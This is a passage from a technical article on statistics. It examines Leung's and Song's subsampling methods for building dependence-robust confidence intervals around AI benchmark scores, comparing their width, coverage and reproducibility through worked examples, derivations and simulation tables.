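1. Compute the standard deviation of all $n$ scores, $\hat s = \sqrt{\sum_i d_i^2/n}$. For scores of 0 and 1 this is $\sqrt{\bar s(1-\bar s)}$.
2. Choose a number of draws $R$ much smaller than $n$. Leung suggests $\sqrt n$.
3. Draw $R$ items at random, with replacement, and call the average of their scores $m^*$.
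4. Report the 95% interval $m^* \pm 1.96\,\hat s/\sqrt R$.

The running example has 1,000 items and a score of 70%, so $R$ is 32 and $\hat s$ is 0.458. The half-width is $1.96 \times 0.458/\sqrt{32}$, or 15.9 points. If the model answers 21 of the 32 drawn items correctly, $m^*$ is 65.6% and the interval runs from about 50% to 82%. The interval is centred on the mean of the 32 drawn items, so a different subsample could move it.

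The half-width is also the naive half-width multiplied by $\sqrt{n/R}$, which is 5.6 here. This factor contains no information about the dependence.

### Why the interval works

Leung's argument splits the standardised error of $m^*$ in two:

$$\frac{\sqrt R\,(m^*-\mu)}{\hat s} \;=\; \underbrace{\frac{\sqrt R\,(m^*-\bar s)}{\hat s}}_{\text{resampling part}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sqrt{\frac{R}{n}}\cdot\frac{\sqrt n\,(\bar s-\mu)}{\hat s}}_{\text{bias part}}$$

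With the benchmark held fixed, each draw is an independent pick from a list of $n$ scores with mean $\bar s$ and standard deviation $\hat s$, however the items were produced. The resampling part therefore has mean zero and variance exactly one, and by the central limit theorem for independent draws it approaches a normal distribution as $R$ grows, even if the average of the whole benchmark is not normal.

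All the dependence between items is in the bias part. Leung calls it a bias because it is fixed once the benchmark exists, although it would vary from one benchmark to another. Root-n consistency keeps $\sqrt n(\bar s-\mu)$ bounded, and the factor $\sqrt{R/n}$ shrinks to zero if $R$ grows more slowly than $n$, so only the resampling part remains in large samples.

In the running example, drawing the subsample adds an error with a standard deviation of 8.1 points to the benchmark's own error of 3.75 points. The combined standard deviation is 8.9 points, but Leung's interval allows only for the 8.1, so it covers $\mu$ about 92% of the time. Neither this interval nor the naive one accounts for the error from dependence, whose size is unknown. That error is most of the total for the naive interval, but it matters little for Leung's because the draw adds a larger error of known size.

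Leung's Theorem 1 makes this precise for identically distributed scores. As $n$ grows, $R$ must go to infinity while $R/n$ goes to zero, and three conditions must hold:

- The average score is root-n consistent.
- $\hat s^2$ converges to a positive number.
- The average of $|s_i|^{2+\delta}$ stays bounded for some $\delta > 0$.

The last condition always holds for scores between 0 and 1. When every score is 0 or 1, the second follows from the first, because $\hat s^2$ equals $\bar s(1-\bar s)$ and $\bar s$ converges to $\mu$. The only exceptions are systems that would pass every item or fail every item. So for most benchmarks, the guarantee depends only on root-n consistency.

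Some restriction of this kind is unavoidable. Kojevnikov and Song show that when an analyst doesn't know the dependence and has no upper limit on the variance of $\sqrt n(\bar s-\mu)$, no test can both control its error rate under every possible dependence and be certain to detect a wrong mean in a large enough sample. Song's and Leung's conditions exclude that case, so their results do not contradict this one.

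### How many items to draw

A larger $R$ gives a shorter interval but a larger bias part. The table shows both effects in the running example, with coverage calculated from the normal approximation.

| Items drawn ($R$) | Half-width (points) | Coverage of nominal 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 28.4 | 94% |
| 32 | 15.9 | 92% |
| 100 | 9.0 | 87% |
| 320 | 5.0 | 73% |
| 1,000 | 2.8 | 52% |

With 1,000 draws, the interval is as short as the naive one but covers the true value slightly less often, because the random draw adds noise.

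Leung chooses $R$ by minimising the sum of two rates. The bias part is of order $\sqrt{R/n}$, and the error of $m^*$ around $\bar s$ is of order $1/\sqrt R$. Setting the derivative of the sum to zero gives

$$\frac{1}{2\sqrt{Rn}} = \frac{1}{2R^{3/2}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad R = \sqrt n,$$

and both terms then equal $n^{-1/4}$.

Leung presents this as a heuristic and leaves better choices to future work. The two terms are in different units, since the first is a multiple of the interval's standard error and the second is a distance on the score scale. The sum also ignores how strong the dependence is. The standard deviation of the bias part is roughly $\sqrt{RD/n}$, where $D$ is the design effect. Using that in the sum would give $R = \sqrt{n/D}$, which is 12 draws in the running example, with a half-width of 26 points. But an evaluator who knew $D$ could correct the naive standard error directly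 and wouldn't need the method.

The rule also assumes root-n consistency. If the error of the average shrinks only at the rate $n^{-\delta}$, Leung's condition becomes $\sqrt R\,n^{-\delta} \to 0$. With $\sqrt n$ templates of $\sqrt n$ items each, $\delta$ is 1/4 and the suggested $R$ is too large.

Leung discusses an alternative suggested by Eric Auerbach that has similar power and needs no resampling. The analyst adds artificial normal noise to the full average and uses the standard deviation of the noise as the standard error. If the noise shrinks more slowly than $1/\sqrt n$, it eventually becomes much larger than the unknown error. Leung doesn't consider this a serious practical option, because choosing the amount of noise "literally corresponds to choosing the size of the standard error".

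Much the same objection applies to the mean-type interval. Drawing 32 items adds 8.1 points of noise to the full average, and the choice of $R$ sets that amount. Leung defends resampling on the grounds that the theory limits how large $R$ can credibly be and that simulations support the suggested values. But the limit for the mean-type statistic, $R/n \to 0$, describes a sequence of growing benchmarks, so it does not determine whether 100 draws are too many for a single benchmark of 1,000 items.

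### The loss of precision

In the running example, an evaluator who knew the templates would report an interval of plus or minus 7.4 points. Without the templates, the mean-type interval is plus or minus 15.9 points. The evaluator has run the system on 1,000 items, but at least 968 of them contribute only to $\hat s$. As a result, the method misses differences that matter on a leaderboard. A test based on it rejects a wrong value of $\mu$ 80% of the time only if that value is off by about 23 points. With clustered standard errors, 10.5 points would be enough.

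With $R = \sqrt n$, the half-width is $1.96\,\hat s\,n^{-1/4}$, so halving it takes 16 times as many items, compared with four times as many for a conventional interval. The table assumes a score of 70%, templates of 20 items, and extra items that come from new templates.

| Items | Items drawn | Mean-type half-width (points) | Clustered half-width (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 32 | 15.9 | 7.4 |
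| 16,000 | 126 | 8.0 | 1.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 2.8 | 0.2 |

The mean-type interval needs about 22,000 items to become as short as the clustered interval is with 1,000.

Song and Leung both describe the slower rate as a trade-off for robustness. Song adds that some loss of power may do little harm when the number of observations is very large. This is plausible for web data with millions of records, but most benchmarks have only hundreds or thousands of items. Leung says the aim is to offer a usable method where little is known about the dependence, not to compete with existing methods where they apply.

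### Song's version with larger subsamples

Song draws $R$ subsamples of $b$ different items each, instead of $R$ single items. With $m^*$ now the average over all $Rb$ draws, the test statistic for a hypothesised mean $\mu$ is

$$T = \frac{Rb\,(m^*-\mu)^2}{\hat s^2} - \frac{Rb}{n}.$$

The analyst rejects a value of $\mu$ if $T$ is too large, and the confidence interval contains every value that isn't rejected. For a 95% interval, the cut-off can be 3.84, the 95th percentile of the square of a standard normal variable. Alternatively, the analyst can redraw the subsamples many times, compute the first term each time with $\bar s$ in place of $\mu$, and use the 95th percentile of the results.

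Subtracting $Rb/n$ corrects for the bias part, whose square adds about $RbD/n$ to the first term on average. Song derives a correction of this kind, with $1 + n\lambda_n(2)$ in place of $D$. That quantity is unknown, so the published statistic uses the value for independent items, $D = 1$. The correction vanishes in large samples, but Song includes it because it stabilises the test in smaller ones.

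Song's conditions limit how often small random sets of items are dependent. The product $Rb\,(\lambda_n(2) + 1/n)$ must go to zero, and $b^k\lambda_n(k)$ must stay bounded for sets of two, three and four items. If the items have a dependency graph with bounded degree, these conditions reduce to

$$\frac{Rb}{n} \to 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{b^2}{n} \text{ bounded}.$$

The subsample size $b$ does not have to grow, and setting $b = 1$ gives Leung's statistic except for the subtraction. The test can detect errors in $\mu$ of order $1/\sqrt{Rb}$, so its precision depends on the total number of draws, $Rb$, and hardly at all on how the analyst divides them into subsamples.

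An early draft of Leung's paper, *Dependence-Robust Inference Using Randomized Subsampling* (2017), also used subsamples and suggested $R = b = n^{1/4}$. For 1,000 items, this gives about six subsamples of six items and a half-width of 15 points. The later version draws single items, so the user chooses one number instead of two.

Song's simulations used $R = \sqrt n$ and $b = n^{1/3}$. These values satisfy the conditions, but $Rb/n$ shrinks only like $n^{-1/6}$. With 1,000 items, they give 32 subsamples of ten items each. In the running example, the half-width would be about 5 points and the coverage about 75%, even with the bias adjustment. The square of the bias part would average 2.1, and the adjustment would remove only 0.32 of it.

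### Use on AI benchmarks

Searches of arXiv find no AI evaluations that use Song's or Leung's statistics. Leung's empirical application concerns the number of links per member in social networks.

AI researchers draw random subsets of benchmarks, usually to save money. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026) treats the table of items and scores as fixed and looks for small subsets that reproduce the full-benchmark score. *Bounded Difference Concentration for Infinitely Exchangeable Sequences* (Lin, Frei and de la Peña, 2026) derives a limit on the gap between a random subset's average and the full average, and applies it to MMLU, a test of knowledge in many academic and professional subjects. Variation common to all the items doesn't affect this gap because it moves both averages equally.

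That gap is the resampling part of Leung's split, and it is the only error that matters to someone who wants the score on those particular items. Lin and colleagues separately assess how reliable the full MMLU score is by fitting a model of the variation between subjects and domains, which requires labels.

*How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) comes close to the problem that Song and Leung address. Its main analysis resamples items independently within each benchmark, and the paper acknowledges that this leaves out unknown template dependence in GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. In speech recognition, *Modeling Dependent Structure for Utterances in ASR Evaluation* (2022) instead infers from the data which recorded utterances belong together and resamples them in blocks. In one comparison of two systems, this made the interval about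 40% wider than resampling single utterances did. The mean-type interval in the running example is 460% wider than the naive one, and at that width few leaderboard differences would remain statistically significant.

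## Intervals from randomly drawn pairs of items

The mean-type interval is wide because it allows only a few dozen draws. Song and Leung both studied a second statistic, built from products of two items' errors, that allows thousands of draws. In the running example, its interval is typically about half as wide.

### The U-type statistic and its bias

To test a hypothesised mean $\mu$, the analyst draws $R$ pairs at random, with two different items in each pair. The same pair may come up more than once. If $a_r$ and $b_r$ are the scores of the two items in pair $r$, then Leung's U-type statistic for a single score is

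$$T(\mu) = \frac{1}{\sqrt R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\frac{(a_r-\mu)(b_r-\mu)}{\hat s^2},$$

where $\hat s$ is again the standard deviation of all $n$ scores. The name comes from the U-statistic, an average over all pairs. The test rejects $\mu$ at the 5% level if $T(\mu)$ exceeds 1.645, the 95th percentile of the standard normal distribution. Only large positive values count against $\mu$. If $\mu$ is too low, both deviations in a pair tend to be positive, and if it is too high, both tend to be negative. The product tends to be positive either way.

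With the benchmark held fixed, the pairs are independent draws from a known list. The sum is therefore nearly normal for large $R$, and its variance is close to 1. Its mean is the bias, which we get by averaging the product over all pairs of different items:

$$\text{bias} = \frac{\sqrt R}{n-1}\left[\frac{n(\bar s-\mu)^2}{\hat s^2} - \frac{\sum_i (s_i-\mu)^2}{n\,\hat s^2}\right]$$

At the true mean, the first fraction in the brackets averages about $D$, the design effect, and the second is close to 1. Root-n consistency keeps the bracketed expression bounded as $n$ grows, so the bias is of order $\sqrt R/n$. This bias vanishes if $R$ grows more slowly than $n^2$, whereas for the mean-type statistic $R$ must grow more slowly than $n$.

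The U-type bias is smaller because it is proportional to the square of the full average's error, whereas the mean-type bias is proportional to the error itself. In the running example, the full average is typically off by 3.75 points, or 0.082 standard deviations of a single score, and the square of 0.082 is 0.0067. With 1,000 draws, the mean-type bias would typically be 2.6 times the standard deviation of the draw, while the U-type bias would average about 0.2 times the standard deviation of the draw.

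### How many pairs to draw

Squaring also weakens the signal. If the hypothesised mean is off by $\delta$, the expected product rises by only $\delta^2$, and $T$ rises by $\sqrt R\,\delta^2/\hat s^2$. The test starts to detect the error when $\delta$ is about $\hat s/R^{1/4}$, so halving the detectable error takes 16 times as many pairs. But drawing more pairs takes almost no extra computation, because the system has already answered every item.

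Leung again chooses $R$ by minimising the sum of two rates, here $\sqrt R/n$ for the bias and $R^{-1/4}$ for the detectable error. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\frac{1}{2n\sqrt R} = \frac{1}{4R^{5/4}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad R^{3/4} = \frac n2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad R = \left(\frac n2\right)^{4/3}.$$

The detectable error then shrinks like $n^{-1/3}$, compared with $n^{-1/4}$ for the mean-type statistic and $n^{-1/2}$ for a conventional test. For 1,000 items the rule gives 3,969 pairs, so each item appears in about eight of them. As before, the rule is a heuristic that does not account for the strength of the dependence.

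Leung found similar results in simulations with $R$ between 0.6 and 1.4 times the recommended value. Results varied more in an application to real data, which tested whether a power law or an exponential distribution better describes the number of links per member in a network. For a citation network with 233 members, the test favoured the exponential at the smallest and the two largest of five values of $R$. It could not separate the two distributions at the other two values, which included the recommended one. Because the results did not change steadily with $R$, chance in which pairs were drawn probably contributed.

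### Incomplete U-statistics

An average over only some of the pairs is called an incomplete U-statistic. Statisticians usually leave pairs out to save computing time. Chen and Kato (2017), in *Randomized incomplete U-statistics in high dimensions*, studied such averages for independent observations, including the degenerate case. The product $(x-\mu)(y-\mu)$ is degenerate because its expected value is zero given the score of either item.

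Chen and Kato prove that the average of a degenerate product over randomly drawn pairs approaches a normal distribution if the analyst draws far fewer than $n^2$ pairs, whereas the average over all pairs does not. They also show that this condition is necessary even for a single score. Leung's theorem has the same condition.

They also summarise an earlier result that describes what happens when the number of pairs is not so small. The error then has two independent parts, a normal one from the draw and a skewed one from the complete average. If the items are dependent but their average is still close to normal, the same split gives

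$$T(\mu) \approx Z + \frac{\sqrt R}{n}\left(D\,\chi^2 - 1\right)$$

at the true mean, where $Z$ is standard normal and $\chi^2$ is the square of another, independent standard normal variable. With $R = 3{,}969$ and $n = 1{,}000$, the factor $\sqrt R/n$ is 0.063. For independent items the second part hardly matters. At the running example's design effect of 6.7, it makes the test reject the true mean too often.

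### Solving for the interval

Leung notes that the U-type test yields a confidence interval by inversion: the interval contains every $\mu$ that the test does not reject. Because $T(\mu)$ is quadratic in $\mu$, we can solve for its ends directly. Let $m$ be the average of all $2R$ drawn scores, and let $c$ be the average of $a_r b_r$ minus $m^2$, which is the covariance between the two scores in the drawn pairs. Multiplying out the products gives

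$$T(\mu) = \frac{\sqrt R}{\hat s^2}\left[(\mu-m)^2 + c\right],$$

and $T(\mu) \le 1.645$ then means

$$\mu = m \pm \sqrt{\frac{1.645\,\hat s^2}{\sqrt R} - c}.$$

When every score is 0 or 1, the analyst needs only three counts from the draw. The table shows four possible draws of 3,969 pairs from the running example, where the full score is 70%.

| Both items passed | One passed | Both failed | 95% interval |
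|---|---|---|---|
| 1,930 | 1,700 | 339 | 70.0% ± 9.9 points |
| 1,945 | 1,667 | 357 | 70.0% ± 7.4 points |
| 1,960 | 1,640 | 369 | 70.0% ± 4.8 points |
| 1,971 | 1,618 | 380 | empty |

The random draw of pairs mainly affects the interval's width. The centre has a standard deviation around the full average of only $\hat s/\sqrt{2R}$, or 0.5 points, compared with 8.1 points for the mean-type interval. The covariance $c$ is close to zero on average, which gives the typical half-width of about 7.4 points, but its standard deviation, $\hat s^2/\sqrt R$, is more than half the size of the other term under the square root. About half of all draws give a half-width between 5.9 and 8.9 points.

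A short interval therefore doesn't indicate precision. It arises when the drawn pairs contain, by chance, a few too many matching scores, which brings the test close to rejecting every value. If $c$ exceeds $1.645\,\hat s^2/\sqrt R$, the test rejects every value and the confidence set is empty. This happens in about 5% of draws from a large benchmark and 4.3% in the running example, and is unrelated to the benchmark's quality.

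As $n$ grows, the bias disappears and practically every non-empty interval contains the true mean. The misses that the theory allows, 5% of draws, are then nearly all empty sets. With 1,000 independent items, coverage is 95.0% by the approximation above, with 4.3% of sets empty and 0.7% non-empty but wrong. In the running example, coverage is about 87%, and 8% or 9% of draws give a non-empty interval that misses the target. Redrawing after every empty set would raise coverage there to about 91%.

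Miglioli and Awan (2025), in *Incomplete U-Statistics of Equireplicate Designs*, replace random pairs with balanced sets of pairs in which every item appears equally often. For a given number of pairs, these sets minimise the variance of averages over pairs. With 4,000 pairs and each of the 1,000 items in exactly eight, $m$ would equal the full average, so the half-point variation in the centre would disappear. The width would still vary, because it depends on which scores are paired. Miglioli and Awan also assume independent observations, and their proof of normality covers designs in which the number of pairs grows more slowly than $n^{4/3}$, which narrowly excludes Leung's recommended number.

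### Width and coverage in the running example

The typical half-width of 7.4 points equals that of the clustered interval only by coincidence. With the recommended $R$, the U-type half-width is typically $1.28\,\hat s\,(n/2)^{-1/3}$, regardless of the dependence between items. If the intraclass correlation were 0.6 instead of 0.3, the clustered half-width would rise to about 10 points, while the U-type half-width would typically still be 7.4.

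The table follows the running example as the benchmark grows by adding new templates of 20 items.

| Items | Pairs drawn | Typical U-type half-width (points) | U-type coverage | Clustered half-width (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3,969 | 7.4 | 87% | 7.4 |
| 16,000 | 160,000 | 2.9 | 93% | 1.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 39.7 million | 0.7 | 95% | 0.2 |

Halving the half-width takes eight times as many items for the U-type interval and 16 times as many for the mean-type interval. Once its coverage is close to 95%, the U-type interval is much wider than the clustered one.

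In the benchmark of 1,000 items, the U-type test rejects a wrong mean 80% of the time if that mean is off by about 11 points. For the same rejection rate, the mean-type test needs an error of about 23 points and the clustered test needs 10.5. The comparison makes the U-type test look better than it is, because it also rejects the true mean 13% of the time.

### Song's version and its critical values

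As with the mean-type statistic, Song draws $R$ subsamples of $b$ items each. The U-type version uses the products for all pairs within a subsample:

$$T_b(\mu) = \frac{1}{\sqrt R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\left[\frac1b\sum_{i\neq j}\frac{(s_i-\mu)(s_j-\mu)}{\hat s^2}\right] - \frac{\sqrt R\,(b-1)}{n}$$

The inner sum runs over the items of subsample $r$ and counts each pair in both orders. When $b = 2$, the bracket is a single product, and the statistic is the same as Leung's except for the subtraction. If the items have a dependency graph with bounded degree, the conditions are that $Rb^2/n^2$ goes to zero and $b^2/n$ stays bounded. In general, the conditions also limit the dependence within random sets of four items, because the variance of the bias involves products of two pairs.

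Song's theorem states that $T_b$ is approximately standard normal at the true mean. As printed, this is right only for $b = 2$. A subsample contains $b(b-1)/2$ different pairs. When the items are independent, the products for different pairs are uncorrelated, and each has variance 1. Since the sum counts every product twice, the variance of the bracket is

$$\frac{1}{b^2}\cdot 4\cdot\frac{b(b-1)}{2} = 2\left(1-\frac1b\right).$$

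The factor $2(1-1/b)$ equals 1 at $b = 2$ and 1.75 at $b = 8$, and approaches 2 as $b$ grows. The published proof uses the variance of a single pair's product for every $b$, so when $b > 2$ the cut-off of 1.645 is too low and the test rejects too often. Dividing the sum by $\sqrt{2(1-1/b)}$ before subtracting the adjustment would correct the error.

Song's alternative cut-offs, called permutation critical values after the random reorderings used to pick the subsamples, need no correction. They are computed by redrawing the subsamples (1,000 times in the simulations) with $\bar s$ in place of $\mu$, as for the mean-type statistic. The redrawn sums have the same spread as the sum in the test statistic, including the factor $2(1-1/b)$, so their percentile already accounts for that factor. With 500 items and 500 subsamples of eight, the percentile is about 1.86.

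The choice of cut-off matters little for single pairs. In the running example, the permutation cut-off is about 1.58, which is slightly below 1.645 because the products of deviations from $\bar s$ are slightly negative on average.

### Rate dominance

A fair comparison of the two statistics requires equal bias. Song therefore allows both tests an error of the same order, $\omega$, in how often they reject the true mean. The argument is simplest for single items and single pairs.

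The mean-type error is of order $\sqrt{R/n}$, so keeping it within a permitted error $\omega$ allows about $n\omega^2$ draws. The detectable error is then $1/\sqrt R$, or $1/(\omega\sqrt n)$. The U-type error is of order $\sqrt R/n$ when $R$ grows faster than $n$, so the same limit allows about $n^2\omega^2$ pairs. The detectable error is then $R^{-1/4}$, or $1/\sqrt{\omega n}$. The ratio of the U-type detectable error to the mean-type one is $\sqrt\omega$, which goes to zero as the permitted error shrinks. Song proves a result of this kind for tests with permutation critical values and says that the U-type test "rate-dominates" the mean-type test with size control. Size is the rate at which a test rejects a true hypothesis.

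The theorem assumes continuous data, so it does not formally cover scores of 0 and 1. But the comparison of bias and sensitivity does not need continuity, and the running example shows the same pattern. When both intervals cover the target about 87% of the time, the half-width is typically 7.4 points for the U-type interval and 9.0 for the mean-type. At about 92% coverage, which takes 1,000 pairs or 32 single items, the half-widths are 10.5 and 15.9 points, so pairs have a larger advantage at the higher coverage.

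### Simulations with weak dependence

Song simulated normally distributed data with $n$ = 500, 1,000 and 2,000 observations. The U-type statistic used $R = n$ subsamples of about $n^{1/3}$ observations. With 500 independent observations, the nominal 95% U-type interval covered the true mean 91.9% of the time with the normal cut-off and 94.6% with permutation critical values. The mean-type interval covered it about 93% of the time with either type of critical value.

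The normalisation explains both the shortfall in coverage and why it grew with more data. With subsamples of eight, a variance of 1.75 and the published bias adjustment, the normal approximation predicts coverage of about 92%. At 2,000 observations, the subsamples had about 13 members and the variance was closer to 2. Coverage fell to 90.9% with the normal cut-off but stayed at 94.5% with permutation critical values. If the subsamples kept growing with $n$, coverage with the normal cut-off would tend towards 88%.

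Dependence had little effect on coverage in the simulations with dependency graphs. Song gave linked observations shared random shocks and used two kinds of random graph. One kind links pairs with equal probability, and in the other, new members tend to link to well-connected ones. Coverage of the U-type intervals was between 90.7% and 91.9% with the normal cut-off and between 94.1% and 94.9% with permutation values. Denser graphs did not visibly worsen coverage. Song remarks that this may be because the design weakens the correlation between linked observations as the number of links grows.

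The U-type interval was also better at excluding wrong values. With 2,000 independent observations and permutation critical values, it contained a value 0.12 standard deviations from the truth in 4.6% of cases, compared with 26.7% for the mean-type interval. The figures were almost the same for observations with a dependency graph. On a benchmark with a score of 70%, 0.12 standard deviations would be 5.5 points.

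Leung's main simulation resembles a benchmark with two items per source. It has families of two people, spread over 20 cities. Each person's outcome is a true mean of 1 plus two random amounts with equal variance, one shared by the family and one specific to the person. The correlation within families is therefore 0.5, and the design effect is 1.5. The city has no effect. The table shows how often each test, run at the 5% level with the recommended numbers of draws, rejected the true mean (size) and a wrong mean of 1.5 (power).

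| Test | Size, 200 people | Power, 200 people | Size, 1,000 people | Power, 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-type | 6.3% | 27.9% | 5.7% | 51.6% |
| U-type | 6.1% | 73.1% | 5.3% | 99.97% |
| t-test, clustered by city | 6.9% | 98.2% | 7.0% | 100% |
| t-test, clustered by family | 5.3% | 98.4% | 5.2% | 100% |
| t-test, each person separate | 11.4% | 99.2% | 11.2% | 100% |

The t-test that treats each person separately corresponds to the naive standard error, and it rejects the true mean more than twice as often as it should. Clustering by city accounts for all the real dependence but leaves only 20 groups, so it also rejects slightly too often. Clustering by family works best, but the analyst must know the families. The U-type test doesn't require this and has nearly the right size at 1,000 people, and its loss of power is visible only in the smaller sample. However, the wrong mean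 is easy to detect because it lies 0.35 standard deviations from the true mean, equivalent to 16 points on a benchmark with a score of 70%.

These results also agree with the approximation used to calculate the coverage figures for the running example. For 1,000 people and a design effect of 1.5, the approximation predicts that the U-type test rejects the true mean 5.5% of the time, close to the simulated 5.3%. It predicts 13% at a design effect of 6.7.

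Leung's U-type test can reject the true value too often in small samples, even when the dependence is weak. In two simulations of network statistics, the test at the recommended $R$ rejected the true value 10% and 11% of the time with 100 observations, and just under 7% with 1,000. In a third simulation, which measured how a treatment spills over to people's contacts, it rejected the true value between 4% and 5% of the time at every sample size. With 1,000 people, it rejected a wrong value 97% of the time, compared with 31% for the mean-type test. Leung recommends the U-type statistic for smaller samples because of this extra power, and considers the simple interval to be the mean-type statistic's main appeal.

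## Making the interval the same for every analyst

Two analysts who apply the same method to the same scores will usually report different intervals, because each draws different items. In the running example, where the full score is 70%, the centre of the mean-type interval varies from draw to draw with a standard deviation of 8.1 points. Roughly half of all draws give an interval that contains 55%, so two analysts checking whether the scores rule out a true mean of 55% would reach opposite conclusions about half the time.

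Leung notes that disagreements between analysts become rare in large samples, which is true for values well away from the true mean. But each analyst rejects the true mean in about 5% of draws, so two analysts disagree about it 9.5% of the time, however large the benchmark is.

Methods that split a data set at random have a similar problem. Ritzwoller and Romano (2023), in *Reproducible Aggregation of Sample-Split Statistics*, reanalysed data on 390 candidates from an election experiment in Sierra Leone. They used a standard procedure to select the characteristics that best predict a candidate's support. The two most common outcomes, each with a probability above 20%, were a model with 14 characteristics and a model with none, depending only on the random split. Ritzwoller and Romano add that researchers have an incentive to report significant results. If a test rejects the true mean in 5%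 of draws, an analyst who tries ten random seeds (the numbers that start a random number generator) has a 40% chance of at least one rejection.

For split samples, the usual remedy is to average the estimates over many splits. *Training and Testing with Multiple Splits* (2025) proves that more splits make the result more reproducible. Averaging the centres of mean-type intervals would not work, because 1,000 draws of 32 items amount to 32,000 draws from a benchmark of 1,000 items. The average would settle at 70%, and the random noise that makes the benchmark's own error relatively small would disappear. Song therefore averages the test decisions instead.

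### The randomised confidence function

The analyst repeats the whole draw $L$ times and tests each possible mean $\mu$ at level $a$ on every draw. The randomised confidence function $f_L(\mu; a)$ is the share of draws on which the test does not reject $\mu$. As $L$ grows, it approaches a function $f(\mu; a)$ that depends only on the scores and the chosen settings, so every analyst who uses the same scores and settings gets the same $f$.

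In the running example, with tests at the 5% level, the function is about 0.95 at 70%, just under 0.8 at 60% and 80%, and about a third at 50% and 90%. Song proves that as the sample grows, the function approaches 0.95 at the true mean and zero at any value a fixed distance away.

The idea resembles the fuzzy confidence intervals in Geyer and Meeden's *Fuzzy and Randomized Confidence Intervals and P-Values* (2005). A fuzzy interval gives each value a degree of membership between 0 and 1, instead of simply including or excluding it. Geyer and Meeden developed it for discrete data, such as counts of right answers, where the best tests sometimes require a random decision and conventional intervals perform badly in small samples. Song's method is random for a different reason. Its test is valid only when the number of draws is limited, so the analyst cannot remove the randomness by drawing more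 items for each test.

### The fixed set and the constant β

Most readers want an interval, not a curve. Song and Leung obtain one by choosing a constant $\beta$ between 0 and $\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is 0.05 for a 95% interval. The fixed set contains every $\mu$ that satisfies

$$f(\mu;\,\alpha-\beta) \ge 1-\alpha.$$

Each test has level $\alpha-\beta$ instead of the usual $\alpha$, so it rejects slightly less often. A value stays in the set if at least 95% of the tests accept it. Song used $\beta = 0.005$ in simulations.

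For the mean-type statistic, we can calculate the set without drawing anything. Given the scores, the standardised error of the subsample mean is approximately a standard normal variable plus

$$\delta = \frac{\sqrt R\,(\bar s-\mu)}{\hat s}.$$

If $z$ is the two-sided cut-off at level $\alpha-\beta$, then

$$f(\mu;\alpha-\beta) \approx \Phi(z-\delta)-\Phi(-z-\delta) \approx 1-\alpha+\beta - z\,\varphi(z)\,\delta^2,$$

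where $\varphi$ is the normal density and the second approximation holds for small $\delta$. With $\beta = 0.005$, the tests have level 0.045 and $z$ is 2.005. The function is 0.955 at the full average and falls to 0.95 when $\delta$ reaches 0.216. One unit of $\delta$ is $\hat s/\sqrt R$, or 8.1 points, so the fixed set is 70% plus or minus 1.75 points.

That is narrower than the naive interval of plus or minus 2.8 points. The fixed set would cover the target only 77% of the time even if all 1,000 items were independent, and with the templates it does so 36% of the time.

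The table repeats the calculation for other values of $\beta$. Its last column gives the design effect an analyst would have to assume to get a conventional interval of the same width.

| β | Half-width (points) | Coverage, independent items | Coverage, running example | Equivalent design effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 1.75 | 77% | 36% | 0.4 |
| 0.01 | 2.6 | 92% | 50% | 0.8 |
| 0.02 | 3.9 | 99% | 71% | 1.9 |
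| 0.04 | 7.5 | almost 100% | 96% | 7.0 |
| 0.045 | 9.4 | almost 100% | 99% | 11 |

At $\beta = 0.04$, the set happens to suit the running example, whose design effect is 6.7, but an analyst could not tell from the scores to choose that value. The U-type statistic is just as sensitive to $\beta$. With the recommended 3,969 pairs, its fixed set is about plus or minus 1.9 points at $\beta = 0.005$ and 4.9 points at $\beta = 0.04$. Each set covers the target about 81% of the time, the first with independent items and the second in the running example.

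A small $\beta$ also leaves little room for errors in the normal approximation. The number of right answers among 32 drawn items has a binomial distribution, so we can compute $f$ exactly. At 70%, the exact value is 0.948, which is below the threshold, while the approximation gives 0.955. The exact set at $\beta = 0.005$ consists of two pieces, from 68.1% to 69.4% and from 71.3% to 72.5%, and excludes the benchmark's actual score. At $\beta = 0.04$ this problem disappears, and the exact set runs from 63.5% to 77.1%.

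### Why the theorem still holds

Leung states that the fixed set covers the true mean at least 95% of the time in the limit, first as the number of repeated draws grows and then as the benchmark grows. This is correct. By the approximation above, the half-width of the mean-type set is

$$\frac{\hat s}{\sqrt R}\sqrt{\frac{\beta}{z\,\varphi(z)}}.$$

For any fixed $\beta$, the width of the confidence set shrinks like $1/\sqrt R$, while the error of the full average shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. Since $R$ grows more slowly than $n$, the set eventually becomes much wider than the error, and its coverage tends to 100%.

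It can take many items to get close to the limit. With $R = \sqrt n$ and $\beta = 0.005$, the set reaches 95% coverage at about 6,800 items if they are independent. If the running example grew by adding templates of 20 items, the set would need about 307,000 items to reach the same coverage.

A bound that holds at any sample size is much weaker. *Merging uncertainty sets via majority vote* (Gasparin and Ramdas, 2024) shows that if each interval in a collection misses the target with probability at most $a$, then the set of values found in more than a share $\tau$ of the intervals misses it with probability at most $a/(1-\tau)$, however the intervals depend on each other. In Song's set, $a$ is $\alpha-\beta$ and $1-\tau$ is $\alpha$, so the guaranteed coverage is only $\beta/\alpha$, which is 10% at $\beta = 0.005$ and 80% at $\beta = 0.04$. Even these figures assume that the individual intervals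 have their stated coverage.

Song's simulations appear to contradict this, but their published coverage fits single randomised tests much better than fixed sets. The simulations show coverage near 95% with $\beta = 0.005$ and permutation critical values, and Song reports similar results with $\beta = 0$. By the same kind of calculation, a fixed set from 500 independent observations would cover the true mean only about 75% of the time with $\beta = 0.005$ and about 70% with $\beta = 0$. An early version of the paper also gives a coverage of 0.9487 from 1,000 simulated data sets. This cannot be the proportion of fixed sets that contained the true mean, which would be a multiple of 0.001. It could be an average of the confidence function at the true mean, which measures how often a single random draw accepts that value.

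### The median of many intervals

Gasparin and Ramdas also offer a safer way to remove the randomness. When all the intervals have the same width, as mean-type intervals do, the analyst can keep that width and centre the final interval on the median of their midpoints. If each interval has 95% coverage, the final interval has at least 90% coverage. This guarantee holds even if the analyst keeps adding draws until the median settles.

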